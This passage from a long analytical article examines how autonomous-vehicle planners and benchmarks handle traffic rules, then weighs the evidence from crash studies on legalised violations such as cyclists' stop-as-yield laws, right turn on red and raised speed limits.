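The ranking can also change with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios that uses rulebooks, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which progress may rank above rules about the road so that it can drive against traffic. This suits an ambulance because everyone can recognise one. For an ordinary car, an exception written into the law seems better, because other drivers can read it.

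Some conflicts arise only because the planner does not plan far enough ahead. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car that starts to overtake a long truck shortly before a no-overtaking sign. Every trajectory within its planning horizon looks lawful until the car is nearly at the sign, and by then a violation is unavoidable. The car can avoid the violation by reacting as soon as its sensors detect the sign and moving back to the right in time. But planning further ahead takes more computation, and the planner has to repeat its comparisons continually as traffic moves. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) is one recent attempt to apply a rulebook in real time.

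### Teaching the rules to learned drivers

Many newer planners learn to drive from examples or rewards and have no explicit list of rules to rank. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 planners in simulation on the rules for 34 traffic signs. In some scenes, a sign forbade the shortest route to the destination. A planner succeeded only if it obeyed the sign and also arrived.

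Standard planners succeeded in 2.9 to 9.0 percent of cases. One, CaRL, reached its destination 73.7 percent of the time but succeeded in only 2.9 percent of cases, so an ordinary driving score would have hidden the problem. The result is less surprising because these planners had no explicit information about the rules, but it shows that planners do not learn what signs mean from general driving practice.

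Smirnova and colleagues then trained another planner, PlanT-2, on lawful trajectories and told it which sign was present. Its success rate rose from 5.9 to 72.3 percent, close to the 80.0 percent of the best planner with hand-written constraints. When they hid which signs were present in a smaller test, the rate fell from 72.8 to 15.4 percent, so the planner had clearly learned to use that information. When it knew the sign, it disobeyed in only 3.4 percent of scenes. In another 24.7 percent it obeyed but never reached its destination, sometimes because it crashed or left the road. But most scenes tested a single rule, so the benchmark provides little evidence of what a planner does when rules conflict.

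In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) used formal rules as a training signal. Their model turns camera images and text into steering and throttle commands. They first trained it to imitate an automated expert in a simulator, then rewarded it for passing three checks based on the UK Highway Code. The checks covered speed, following distance and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists.

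The overall pass rate rose from 92.9 to 97.6 percent. The rewards taught the model to slow down every time it had to give way, which it never did after imitation alone. On icy roads, its compliance with the speed check rose from 43.6 to 100 percent. Dagda and colleagues say the starting figure was low because the expert's driving did not always follow the rules. The model still broke the rule on following distance about 6 percent of the time. The same checks supplied the rewards and the test scores, and all the data came from a simulator, so performance on real roads could be considerably worse.

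The reward also does not rank the rules. It gives +1 for each rule that the car satisfies and −1 for each that it violates, averages these over the rules that apply, and adds a small bonus for the share satisfied. If two rules apply and the car breaks one of them, the result is

(1 − 1) / 2 + 0.05 × ½ = 0.025

whichever rule it breaks. Failing to give way to a pedestrian costs the same as following the car ahead slightly too closely. This matters little while the car can satisfy every rule, but when it cannot, the model has no reason to protect the pedestrian first, apart from a separate penalty for departing from what the expert did.

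In *DriveCombo*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions based on the traffic rules of five countries to test 14 models that process both text and images. The best model, GPT-5 pro, answered 86.9 percent correctly when a question involved one rule, but only 44.2 percent when one rule required an action that another prohibited. Guessing among the four options would give 25 percent. Thirty human drivers scored above 98 percent on a sample of the questions.

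Replacing the images with written descriptions raised the best score on conflicts only to 47.4 percent, so poor image recognition was not the main cause. Additional training on such questions raised one smaller model's score to 60.2 percent. The models date from 2025 and much stronger ones have since appeared, so these scores probably understate what current models can do. The answers depend on an order of priority, for which Ma and colleagues cite Chinese traffic law. The human scores suggest that most drivers would accept that order, at least in the cases tested.

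Language models can also help earlier, by finding the law that applies. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* warns that without a structured description of the traffic scene, the models often retrieve irrelevant provisions or miss ones that apply. The paper links the model's reasoning to a classification of traffic scenarios. On Chinese law and 5,897 scenarios, this improved the matching of laws to scenarios by 29.1 percent, the accuracy of the resulting duties by 36.9 percent, and that of the prohibitions by 38.2 percent. Missing a provision is especially dangerous if it contains an exception or a priority, because the planner would then apply the general rule as if nothing overrode it.

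The parked van would make a good test for all these systems. A tester could repeat the scene, changing one condition each time, such as an oncoming car, a bend or a red light ahead of the van, and check that the decision changes only when the law requires it.

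## Legalised violations by cyclists, pedestrians and motorcyclists

Lawmakers sometimes legalise a habitual violation. Crash records from before and after the change can then show whether more people got hurt. Tesla never had this kind of evidence for its rolling stop.

Legalising a violation is easiest to defend when the behaviour mainly endangers the person doing it. At the same speed, a 1,800 kg car carries 20 times as much energy as a cyclist and bicycle weighing 90 kg together, so a cyclist who misjudges a junction is usually hurt far more badly than the driver. Other people still face some risk, because a bicycle can injure a pedestrian.

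### The Idaho stop

In 1982, Idaho passed the first stop-as-yield law, which let cyclists yield at stop signs, originally to reduce the courts' workload. *Bicyclist Stop-as-Yield Law Analysis* (Jackson, Barlow and colleagues, 2024), a study for NHTSA, traces the law to Carl Bianchi, a keen cyclist who worked in the state legislature. Idaho's courts had to process every cyclist ticketed for not stopping completely. Bianchi and his colleagues considered these "technical violations" a waste of the courts' time, and added the change to a revision of the traffic code already under way.

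Under the Idaho law, a cyclist approaching a stop sign must slow down and, "if required for safety", stop. The cyclist must yield to any vehicle that is in the junction or close enough to be an immediate hazard, and may otherwise continue without stopping. The law removed the duty to stop at an empty junction but left the right of way unchanged. It also replaced a rule with a standard, since cyclists have to judge what a "reasonable speed" is. Colorado's 2022 law partly returns to a rule by setting the speed at under 10 mph, and it applies only to cyclists aged 15 or over.

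Accounts differ on what Idaho first allowed cyclists to do at red lights. According to Jackson and colleagues, the 1982 law covered only certain turns, and in 2005 legislators also allowed cyclists to ride straight on after stopping. Meggs (2010) writes in *Bicycle Safety and Choice* that cyclists could at first treat red lights as yield signs, and that the 2005 change made the law stricter. Anyone using Idaho's early record as evidence about red lights would first have to settle which account is right.

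No other state followed for 35 years. Delaware passed a similar law in 2017, Arkansas in 2019, and six more states and Washington, DC, by the end of 2022. Minnesota has since legalised the practice, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Under new law, Minnesota bicyclists can roll through stop signs*. New Mexico's law took effect in July 2025, and NMDOT's *Bicyclists can now treat stop signs as yields, red lights as stops* (2025) puts the total at about a dozen states.

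Some of these states added safeguards. In Delaware, according to Justia's *2020 Delaware Code* (2020), cyclists must still stop completely before a road with three or more lanes, or when a vehicle is already waiting at the same sign. The permission was due to expire in October 2021. The State Police had asked for an expiry date in case crashes at stop signs increased, and legislators later voted unanimously to keep the law, according to Bike Delaware's *Delaware Votes*. In North Dakota, if a cyclist passes a stop sign without stopping and then has a collision, the collision itself is evidence that the cyclist failed to yield, so the legal consequences of a misjudgement fall on the cyclist who made it.

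California's governor vetoed a stop-as-yield bill in 2021 out of concern for children, who may not be able to judge the speed of a car. The transport department in Washington, DC, objected that the city's busy and complex junctions were unsuitable for such a law, but the council passed one anyway.

### What cyclists were already doing

Few cyclists stop completely at stop signs, whether or not the law requires it. Motorists are not much better. One study that Jackson and colleagues cite suggests that as few as 20 percent of drivers stop completely at all-way stops.

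Observations of 73 cyclists in Berkeley, California, fit the pattern of an overly strict rule that people break mainly when it is safe to do so. When there was cross-traffic, 57 percent stopped, the rest slowed down, and nobody rode through at full speed. When there was none, only 3 percent stopped, although 81 percent still slowed. But in Chicago, a quarter of cyclists rode through at full speed even with cross-traffic, which Idaho's law would not allow either.

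Cyclists save energy by slowing down instead of stopping. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so getting back to 10 mph takes 25% less energy from 5 mph than from a standstill. In one small test, a researcher rode two parallel 2.25-mile routes at constant effort. The route with 22 stops took about three minutes longer than the one with 4.

Legalising rolling stops may change cyclists' behaviour only slightly, since most already rolled through stop signs. Many cyclists also don't know about the law. In *Impact of Bicycle Rolling Stop Laws on Safety-Relevant Behaviors*, Hurwitz, Woodside and colleagues surveyed 550 people in Idaho, Oregon and Washington. Even in Idaho, where the law was roughly four decades old, only 43 percent of cyclists and 23 percent of other respondents said they were familiar with it.

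A study of crashes before and after such a law therefore measures the effect of changing the law, not how dangerous rolling through is compared with stopping. If crashes stay the same, it may be because cyclists ride as they did before.

### Comparison groups and exposure

Crashes can rise or fall after a new law for many other reasons, such as bad weather, new bike lanes or a pandemic. A comparison-group study tries to remove these influences by looking at similar places where the law did not change. Suppose that crashes go from *A* to *B* where the law changed, and from *C* to *D* where it did not. Without the new law, the first place would have expected about *A* × *D*/*C* crashes, so the estimated effect is

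(*B*/*A*) / (*D*/*C*)

A result of 1 means no effect, and 0.9 means 10 percent fewer crashes than expected. The method works only if the two places would have followed the same trend without the law, and nobody can check that directly for the period after the law.

Researchers also need to know the exposure, meaning how much people ride, walk or drive. If a city has 100 bicycle crashes in a million trips before the law and 105 in 1.2 million trips afterwards, crashes have risen by 5 percent, but the risk per trip has fallen by 12.5 percent. Supporters of stop-as-yield laws expect them to encourage cycling, so ignoring exposure could make a harmless law look harmful. The pandemic caused the same problem on a larger scale, because it changed how much people rode and drove just as several of these laws took effect.

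### Two figures that campaigners quote

The best-known figure in favour of these laws is a 23 percent fall in bicycle crashes at stop signs in Delaware between the 30 months before the state's law and the 30 months after it. All other bicycle crashes in the state fell by 8 percent. The campaign group Bike Delaware published these numbers, which the State Police supplied, in *Delaware Yield Crash Data*.

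Those other crashes can serve as a rough comparison group. Dividing 0.77 by 0.92 gives 0.84, so stop-sign crashes were about 16 percent lower than expected. That is encouraging, and most of the period came before the pandemic. However, the figure is unreliable if the counts were small. With 100 stop-sign crashes before the law, a drop to 77 would occur by chance about one time in twelve, even before allowing for the uncertainty in the other crashes.

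Others repeated the number without its caveats. NHTSA's *Bicyclist "Stop-As-Yield" Laws and Safety Fact Sheet*, published in 2023, gives the 23 percent without the 8 percent. Streetsblog USA's *New Studies Show No Downsides for Bicycle 'Idaho' Stop* describes the figure as a fall in "conflicts" between cyclists and drivers, a term that would normally include near misses.

The other popular figure comes from Meggs, who found that bicycle injuries in Idaho fell by 14.5 percent in the year after the 1982 law. The figure covers bicycle injuries of every kind across the state, and one year is far too short to show the law's effect. Idaho's bicycle crashes fell by 30 percent in 2017 and rose by more than a third in 2018, with no change in the law. The state's safety plan for 1981 to 1984 described the bicycle injury rate as constant overall.

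Meggs also compared Boise with Sacramento and found 30 to 61 percent fewer injuries per bicycle commuter in Boise. The comparison covers only one point in time, so it cannot show whether Boise was already safer before 1982. Meggs warned that it would be premature to credit the law alone. Jackson and colleagues add that about a quarter of the injured Californian cyclists were 15 or younger. They argue that if the injury count still included these children, Sacramento would look safer than Boise once they were removed.

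There will probably never be a good estimate of how Idaho's law affected crashes in its early years. *Impact Analysis of Bicycle Safety Laws* (Jackson, Retting and Miller, 2021) used crash data from 34 states but had no suitable data from before 1982, so it could only test whether relevant crashes in Idaho had risen or fallen over the years. It found no significant trend.

### Eight metropolitan areas

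Jackson and colleagues published the most detailed study in December 2024. They chose one metropolitan area in each of four states with new laws and paired each with an area in a neighbouring state. They compared crashes at or near junctions in the two years before and after each law.

They found no permanent bicycle counters in these areas, so they estimated exposure from the number of people who cycle to work. They divided this by month, and between city and suburbs, using data from the fitness app Strava. They also adjusted for the amount of driving. Their estimates of the percentage decrease in monthly crash rates due to the law are as follows:

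| New law / comparison area | Suburban stop signs | Suburban signals | Urban stop signs | Urban signals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dover / Lancaster | 5.0 | 6.1 | 0.8 (not significant) | 2.9 |
| Little Rock / Shreveport | 1.3 (not significant) | No estimate | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Spokane / Coeur d'Alene | 5.6 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| Bend / Boise | 7.9 | No estimate | 3.7 | 5.5 |

Every estimate is a decrease, and most are statistically significant. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the findings support stop-as-yield laws. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, partly because two of the comparison areas, Coeur d'Alene and Boise, are in Idaho, where the law had applied since 1982.

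Idaho, the comparison state, already had the law. If the law makes cycling safer, Spokane should have had a higher crash rate than Coeur d'Alene until Washington passed its own law, and the gap should then have closed. Jackson and colleagues report that this happened. But the figures in the last two rows measure the gap *before* the new law, so the 7.9 for Bend does not mean that crashes there fell by 7.9 percent. A gap between two cities can have many causes, and it can also close because the safer city becomes more dangerous. Oregon's law took effect in January 2020, shortly before the pandemic disrupted traffic in both Bend and Boise.

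The raw counts give further reason for doubt. Here are the crashes at stop signs, with city and suburbs added together:

| New law / comparison area | New law: before → after | Comparison: before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dover / Lancaster | 7 → 7 | 40 → 28 |
| Little Rock / Shreveport | 24 → 28 | 8 → 14 |
| Spokane / Coeur d'Alene | 64 → 53 | 18 → 4 |
| Bend / Boise | 14 → 18 | 117 → 60 |

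(The published counts for Spokane and Coeur d'Alene appear to be the wrong way round, judging by other totals in the study, so this table swaps them.)

In three of the four pairs, the comparison area did better than the area with the new law. Only the first two pairs compare a new law with no law. In those two pairs combined, crashes rose from 31 to 35 where the law changed and fell from 48 to 42 where it did not. The areas with the new law therefore had 29 percent more crashes than expected from the trend in the comparison areas. The 95 percent interval, which accounts only for chance, runs from about 32 percent fewer to 144 percent more. Adjusting for exposure could change this result, but the width of the interval shows that the crash counts contain little information about the law's effect.

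It is therefore surprising that so many of the estimates are significant. The estimate for suburban stop signs in Dover is based on five crashes before the law and two after it. A likely explanation is that the statistical model uses the running total of crashes. Each month's total includes all the earlier months, so the data points are not independent, and treating them as independent makes the results look much more certain than they are.

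The results at traffic signals raise another problem. Of the four new laws, only Arkansas's let cyclists ride through a red light after stopping. The other three should have had little or no benefit at signals, but in those states' cities the estimated benefit is larger at signals than at stop signs. Jackson and colleagues included signals because cyclists might wrongly think the law covers them. That is possible, but it would be odd for the misunderstanding to prevent more crashes than the law itself. Some other change in these areas seems at least as likely to explain the results.

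They found almost no change in injury severity. Injuries became slightly less severe in urban Dover, but that result was weak. The average age of the cyclists who crashed did not fall, which is mildly reassuring because a fall could have meant that children made up a larger share of them.

They also found no notable increase in reckless riding. Their evidence was police officers' notes on the crashes, such as whether the cyclist had ignored a sign or failed to yield. These records were patchy and left out reckless cyclists who did not crash. Video of the same junctions before and after a law would be a much better test.

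### Five states

In *Evaluate the Safety Effects of Adopting a Stop-as-Yield Law for Cyclists* (2024), Mahdinia, Griswold and colleagues at the University of California collected bicycle crash data from 2015 to 2021 for five states with stop-as-yield laws and several neighbouring states without them. Their main model used monthly figures from ten states and adjusted for the season, the pandemic and population.

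The crash rate was 8.5 percent higher where a law was in force, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.151). The published figures imply a 95 percent interval from about 3 percent fewer crashes to 21 percent more, so the study found no clear effect but does not rule one out.

This study has far more crashes than the one with eight areas, but most of them have nothing to do with the law. The states did not all record whether a crash happened at a junction, so Mahdinia and colleagues had to count every bicycle crash. Suppose one in five happens at a stop sign. A law that raised those crashes by 25 percent would raise the total by only 5 percent, which is well within the study's margin of error. A reduction of similar size would be just as hard to detect.

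Population is also a poor measure of exposure because it stays the same when more people take up cycling, so the 8.5 percent could partly reflect extra riding. Mahdinia and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis without the pandemic years and counting crashes at stop signs separately. They suggest that California prepare such a study in case it passes a law.

### Teaching people the law in a simulator

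Hurwitz and colleagues at Oregon State University avoided some of these problems by observing behaviour directly in their experiment. Sixty people used a bicycle simulator and a driving simulator, linked so that a cyclist and a driver could meet at a virtual junction. They went through a series of junctions, learned about the stop-as-yield law, and then went through the series again.

Before the lesson, most of the cyclists stopped at every sign. Afterwards, they generally yielded and crossed faster, but more of them stopped when cars were present than when the junction was empty, which is how the law is meant to work. Hurwitz and colleagues concluded that the cyclists were not behaving dangerously.

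They also reported that drivers slowed down more after the lesson when cyclists were present. However, their statistical model does not support a general slowing effect, since the estimated change in drivers' average speed was 0.002 mph (*p* = 0.987). The live meetings were also hard to arrange because both people had to reach the junction at about the same time, and only 71 of the 120 planned meetings happened.

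The most serious limitation is that the cyclists saw the road on a single screen in front of them. Yielding safely depends on looking left and right, which the simulator could not properly test. The participants were also unusually law-abiding at the start, given how few cyclists stop on real streets, so the lesson probably changed their riding much more than a new law would change most people's.

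### Whether a small harm would show up

None of these studies found a significant increase in crashes, and the police figures from Delaware suggest a decrease. Since the laws probably changed behaviour only a little, a large increase in injuries seems unlikely. The evidence that the laws make cycling safer is also weak.

A small harm could easily have gone undetected. A comparison-group study with equal-sized groups would need about 3,400 stop-sign crashes in each group before the law to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent rise. The four areas with new laws in the study by Jackson and colleagues had 109 between them. Pooling data from all the states that now have laws would help, especially because the newer laws took effect after the worst of the pandemic.

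The proposed mechanisms don't settle the matter either. Bike Delaware argues that moving cyclists are easier to see and spend less time in the junction. Jackson and colleagues cite contradictory evidence for the second claim. They report both a higher average speed and a longer crossing time for cyclists who stopped completely than for those who rolled through, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

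Legislators can reasonably accept this much uncertainty when the cyclist who takes the risk also gets the benefit, but a pedestrian on the crossing bears risk without any benefit. NHTSA says in its fact sheet that there is no evidence that these laws have increased conflicts between cyclists and pedestrians. It cites an Australian study that found such collisions are uncommon, but that is weak evidence about the effect of a stop-as-yield law. None of the crash studies above estimated pedestrian injuries separately.

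Laws about cycling on the pavement show how hard that would be. Jackson, Retting and Miller found that, at junctions, states that explicitly allow it had 94 percent fewer bicycle crashes on the roadway and 656 percent more on the pavement than states with no such law. These differences are too extreme to take at face value and come from a handful of states. The researchers also tried to analyse collisions between cyclists and pedestrians, who bear much of the third-party risk, but the records contained too few.

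### Jaywalking, one-way streets and riding between lanes

Virginia, California and New York City have decriminalised jaywalking (crossing the road where or when the rules forbid it). Like cyclists who run stop signs, jaywalkers take most of the risk themselves, although a driver who swerves to avoid a pedestrian can hit somebody else.

The effect of relaxing jaywalking laws is harder to measure than that of stop-as-yield laws, because hardly anyone counts how often people cross away from a crossing. A rise in injuries could therefore mean that crossing the road became more dangerous or that people walked more. Virginia changed its law in 2021, when the pandemic was still distorting traffic. A fair test would compare pedestrian injuries away from crossings with those at crossings, in the same city and over the same years. Police stops need to be measured separately, because a reform could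 reduce them without making anyone safer.

Belgium and London let cyclists ride against the traffic on many one-way streets, a practice called contraflow cycling. Because the permission applies to particular streets, researchers can compare each street before and after the change, using similar streets nearby as controls. If crash records show which way the cyclist was riding, researchers can also separate contraflow crashes from crashes in which the cyclist rode with the traffic. The main third-party risk is to pedestrians who look only in the direction cars come from.

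California allows motorcyclists to ride between lanes of traffic, while Utah and the Australian states allow it only in narrower circumstances, such as passing stopped or slow vehicles. Comparing the injuries of motorcyclists who crashed between lanes with those of motorcyclists who crashed elsewhere would show which crashes are worse, but not which way of riding leads to more crashes. To determine that, researchers would need to know how many miles people ride between lanes and how fast they ride relative to surrounding traffic.

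## Legalised violations by motorists: turning on red and driving faster

Giving motorists more freedom puts much of the added danger on pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars, who save no time in return, whereas a cyclist's rolling stop mainly endangers the cyclist. The United States has relaxed two rules for motorists nationwide, by allowing right turns on red lights and raising speed limits. Both changes produced far more crash data than the stop-as-yield laws did.

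### Turning right on red

Drivers in California and other western states could turn right on a red light after stopping, unless a sign forbade it, long before most other Americans could. Many eastern states allowed the turn only where a sign permitted it, and some did not allow it at all. After the oil crisis, Congress passed the Energy Policy and Conservation Act in 1975, and the federal government used energy funding to push the remaining states towards the western rule, because cars burn fuel while they wait. Every state had adopted it by January 1980, according to *Safety Impact of Permitting Right-Turn-On-Red* (Compton and Milton, 1994), a NHTSA report to Congress. New York City kept its ban.

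Turning right on red saved drivers little time. *The Effect of Right-Turn-On-Red on Pedestrian and Bicyclist Accidents* (Preusser, Leaf and colleagues, 1981) cites a 1976 federal study that put the average saving at 4.6 seconds per turn. The saving was 7.7 seconds in rural areas but only 1.3 seconds in city centres, where there are the most pedestrians.

The law still requires drivers to stop first and then yield to pedestrians and cross-traffic. If everyone did so, the change should have been harmless. To find out whether it was, Preusser and colleagues counted crashes in which a vehicle turning right at traffic lights hit a pedestrian or cyclist, in three states and one city that adopted the rule between 1975 and 1977. They included turns on green, so crashes that merely moved from the green phase to the red one would not look like an increase. The yearly averages were:

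| Place | Pedestrians hit: before → after | Cyclists hit: before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York State, without New York City | 114 → 163 | 98 → 180 |
| Ohio | 91 → 159 | 42 → 78 |
| Wisconsin | 45 → 85 | 27 → 48 |
| New Orleans | 13 → 26 | No data |

Left turns are a natural comparison because the law hardly affected them. As a share of all pedestrian crashes, left-turn crashes fell by about a fifth in Wisconsin and a tenth in Ohio, and rose by about a tenth in New York. Right-turn crashes rose by 86 percent in Wisconsin, 66 percent in Ohio and 45 percent in New York. Ohio's baseline is the weakest because it covers only one year, and for half of that year drivers could already turn on red where a sign allowed it.

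Preusser and colleagues analysed more than 1,000 police reports of crashes on a red signal and found that 67 percent of the pedestrians and 75 percent of the cyclists had come from the driver's right. The driver was typically looking left for a gap in traffic. Pedestrians often said they had seen the car standing at the light and had not expected it to pull forward. Few of the victims died, probably because the cars were moving slowly.

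This is much better evidence than any available for stop-as-yield laws. Places made the change on different dates, crashes rose within a year in all of them, and the mechanism is obvious.

A second study reached a similar result with a comparison group of states. Zador, Moshman and Marcus (1982), in *Adoption of right turn on red*, compared six states that adopted the rule with three whose law stayed the same. Right-turn crashes at traffic lights rose about 21 percent more in the adopting states. Crashes involving a pedestrian rose 57 percent more, and 79 percent more in urban areas. The increase for elderly pedestrians was 110 percent. (Wisconsin appears in both studies, so they are not fully independent.)

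Other researchers disputed the size of the overall effect. Joksch (1982), in *Right-Turn-on-Red and Accidents*, broke the same data down more finely and got 14 percent instead of 21. Zador's own reanalysis, in *Right-Turn-on-Red Laws and Motor Vehicle Crashes*, gave 18 percent. A published comment, *Adoption of Right Turn on Red—Effects on Injury Accidents*, pointed out that the 21 percent included crashes that only damaged property, and that incapacitating injuries had not risen (the change was −0.7 percent and not significant). This is a fair criticism of the headline figure, but it has little bearing on pedestrians, because few collisions with a person damage only property.

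Earlier studies had found little or no increase in crashes, partly because they often looked at all the crashes at a junction. A survey of 14 cities by state highway officials found no overall rise at traffic lights but 37 percent more crashes involving right-turning vehicles. Right turns cause so few of a junction's crashes that even a large increase barely changes the total.

US engineers now mostly accept that turning right on red endangers people outside the car. In the CMF Clearinghouse, a federal database of how road changes affect crashes, the entry *Permit right-turn-on-red* lists 69 percent more collisions with pedestrians and cyclists at junctions that start to allow the turn.

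### The argument from small numbers

Compton and Milton replied that these percentages look large because the starting numbers were small. In four states with suitable records from around 1990, right turns on red accounted for 0.05 percent of all crashes and 0.4 percent of those at traffic lights. Nationally, about 84 fatal crashes a year involved a vehicle turning right where the law allowed the turn on red. The federal data did not record the colour of the light, so the true number of deaths on red lay somewhere between zero and 84 a year, and Compton and Milton thought it might be closer to zero. (Smart Cities Dive, a news site, gives 84 as the total for all eleven years that they examined, which makes the problem look eleven times smaller.)

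More recent Californian figures also suggest that turning on red causes few deaths. A summary from the Mineta Transportation Institute lists 217 deaths in right-turn collisions at intersections between 2011 and 2022. Only 15 of these came from collisions recorded as a failure to yield when turning on red. The police may miss some cases, but the figure of 217 overstates the toll of turning on red because it mostly counts deaths from other crashes.

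The small numbers are a reason to doubt that the change matters much, but they don't cast doubt on whether it caused harm. The increases in the table add up to about 295 more people hit each year in three states with 25 million residents, or roughly 12 per million. If each resident makes one right turn at a light per day and saves the average 4.6 seconds, a million residents save about 470,000 hours a year, or about 40,000 hours for each additional person hit.

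Some legislators would accept that exchange, although drivers gain the hours, a few seconds at a time, and pedestrians and cyclists suffer most of the injuries. Compton and Milton found that 93 percent of turn-on-red crashes involving a pedestrian or cyclist caused an injury. The law was originally meant to save fuel, but that saving has shrunk because hybrid and electric cars use little energy while they wait.

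Congress had asked states to allow right turns on red only as far as was "consistent with safety". Zador and colleagues concluded that states had ignored this condition by adopting the rule indiscriminately. A narrower rule would have kept much of the benefit, since the time savings were greatest in rural areas and the increase in pedestrian crashes was greatest in towns.

### Cities that ban the turn again

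Washington, DC, resisted allowing right turns on red until 1979, when Congress threatened to withhold energy funds. According to the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans push to lift DC’s ‘right turn on red’ ban* (2026), the city gave in but put up "No Turn on Red" signs at 3,100 traffic lights. It banned the turn throughout the city in January 2025, although NBC Washington's *Right turns on red now banned at all DC intersections* reports that the city lacked the money for signs everywhere. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives approved a bill to overturn the ban.

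Other cities are banning right turns on red one area at a time. Alexandria, Virginia, voted in October 2026 to bar them at about 100 intersections. City staff disclosed that these turns accounted for nine of the 73 pedestrian crashes cited to justify the ban, while 41 involved left turns on green (Belmore, 2026, *Board bans right turns on red across Old Town*). The ban could therefore prevent at most about 12 percent of such crashes.

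In 2021, San Francisco put up signs banning turns on red at more than 50 intersections in its Tenderloin district. *Tenderloin No Turn on Red Evaluation*, by the city's transport agency, SFMTA, reports that 92 percent of vehicles complied and that vehicles blocked the crosswalk on red over 70 percent less often. Close calls with pedestrians fell from five to one at the few intersections the agency observed. This drop is encouraging but could easily be luck. Even if each of the six close calls was equally likely to happen before or after the ban, there would be about a one in nine chance of at most one happening afterwards.

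The rate of compliance with "No Turn on Red" signs depends on which drivers are counted. In American observations from the early 1980s, only 3.7 percent of all right-turning drivers disobeyed the signs, but many of the others had no chance to, because they arrived on green or were stuck behind another car. Among drivers who had the chance, 20 percent turned on red.

A 2022 study, cited in WSB-TV's *City hopes new ‘No Turn on Red’ signs will help lower number* (2026), found that No Turn on Red signs cut failures to yield to pedestrians by 92 percent. Some of that drop is automatic, because drivers waiting at the light do not need to yield. They must then turn on green, when pedestrians on the parallel crossing also have a walk signal. The engineer Nicolas Saunier said in CFJC Today's *Cities look to copy Montreal’s ban of right turns on red* that it was "not clear" whether bans are statistically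 safer. The Tenderloin evaluation found no significant change in how often drivers yielded on green, which is mildly reassuring.

In 2003, Quebec legalised right turns on red everywhere except on the island of Montreal. Over the next six years, these turns led to five deaths, 30 major injuries and 622 minor ones, CTV News reported. Because the figures cover only people hurt during turns on red, they don't show how many would have been hit by cars turning on green if the law had not changed.

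San Francisco's transport agency opposes a citywide ban on turning on red because it fears that compliance would fall. Viktoriya Wise, one of its officials, told city supervisors in November 2026 that drivers who meet a no-turn sign at an empty suburban junction will start to ignore it and carry the habit to junctions "where it *is* needed". This general argument against over-inclusive rules may be right, but Rudick asked the agency for supporting data and reports none in *No Turn on Red* (2026). The agency plans to have signs at 600 intersections by the summer of 2027, and about as many will still have none. It could test the theory by checking whether downtown compliance falls as signs spread outwards.

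Mazel (2026) reports in *Street View* that Nashville will soon test bans on turning on red at 59 intersections. If the city chose them at random from a longer list, the other intersections on the list would provide an unusually fair comparison.

### Setting the limit from the speeds that drivers choose

Right turns on red became common only after the law allowed them. Speeding is usually common before the law changes, since most drivers already exceed many limits, and engineers have a standard method for moving a limit towards the speeds people drive. They measure speeds when traffic is light enough for drivers to choose freely, find the speed that 85 percent of drivers do not exceed (the 85th-percentile speed), and set the limit near it, rounded to a multiple of 5 mph.

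Engineers who defend the method argue that most drivers judge a road sensibly, so the police should focus on the fastest 15 percent. They say a much lower limit would turn most people into offenders without slowing them much. David Solomon's 1964 study of American rural highways also found that vehicles travelling near or slightly above the average speed had the fewest crashes. The engineers argue that a limit most drivers respect reduces the differences in speed between vehicles.

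Solomon's result now looks weaker, because some of the slow vehicles in the crashes had probably slowed down to turn, and the roads were rural highways with few pedestrians. The wider problem with basing limits on measured speeds is that, in effect, only drivers influence the limit. Pedestrians bear part of the risk of a higher speed, but the measuring equipment records only vehicles.

Critics also say that the method pushes limits upwards. Suppose that a street has a limit of 35 mph and an 85th-percentile speed of 45. The engineers raise the limit to 45. If drivers always exceed the limit by 10 mph, the next survey finds 55, and the process never ends. If drivers speed up by only 0.35 mph for each extra 1 mph on the sign, it soon stops:

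| Survey | Limit and 85th-percentile speed if drivers always add 10 mph | Limit and 85th-percentile speed if they respond by 35 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 35 and 45 mph | 35 and 45 mph |
| Second | 45 and 55 mph | 45 and 48.5 mph |
| Third | 55 and 65 mph | 50 and about 50 mph |
| Fourth | 65 and 75 mph | 50 and about 50 mph |

In general, if the original limit is *L*, the original gap between the limit and the 85th-percentile speed is *g*, and drivers respond by a share *r*, each increase is *r* times the one before. Ignoring rounding, the limit settles at

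*L* + *g* / (1 − *r*)

which is about 50 mph here. Endless drift therefore requires drivers to respond fully to every new limit (*r* = 1), and the engineers to repeat the survey each time.

Drivers seem to change their speed by much less than the limit changes. Van Benthem (2015) estimated that raising the limit by 10 mph on American highways made traffic 3 to 4 mph faster. The response may be smaller still on ordinary roads. In a 1990s study for the Federal Highway Administration, Martin Parker looked at limits that were raised by up to 15 mph or lowered by up to 20 mph, and found that average speeds generally changed by less than 2 mph.

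These results suggest that the increases stop after one or two steps. Detecting a longer series would require following the same streets through several surveys and comparing them with similar streets where the limit did not change, because speeds can also rise for other reasons, such as quieter cars. The critics are right that a survey taken after an increase partly measures the effect of that increase, but there is little evidence of a continuing spiral.

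US guidance now relies less on the 85th-percentile speed. The 2009 edition of the Federal Highway Administration's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the national rulebook for signs and signals, advised setting speed limits within 5 mph of it. The December 2023 edition makes it one factor among several, including nearby land use, pedestrian activity and past crashes. For main roads through towns and suburbs, it advises engineers not to use the 85th-percentile speed without considering the other factors.

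### What happened when limits went up

The oil crisis also led the United States to adopt a national speed limit of 55 mph in 1974. Congress allowed 65 mph on rural interstates in 1987 and repealed the national limit in 1995. Many drivers had ignored the limit, so its repeal partly legalised what they were already doing.

Within a year of the repeal, 23 states had raised their limits on rural interstates to 70 or 75 mph. *The Effect of Increasing Rural Interstate Speed Limits in the United States* (2002) compares deaths on these roads from 1992 to 1995 with deaths from 1996 to 1999, and includes states that made no change. Deaths were 35 percent higher than expected in the states that raised their limits to 70 mph and 38 percent higher in those that raised them to 75 mph.

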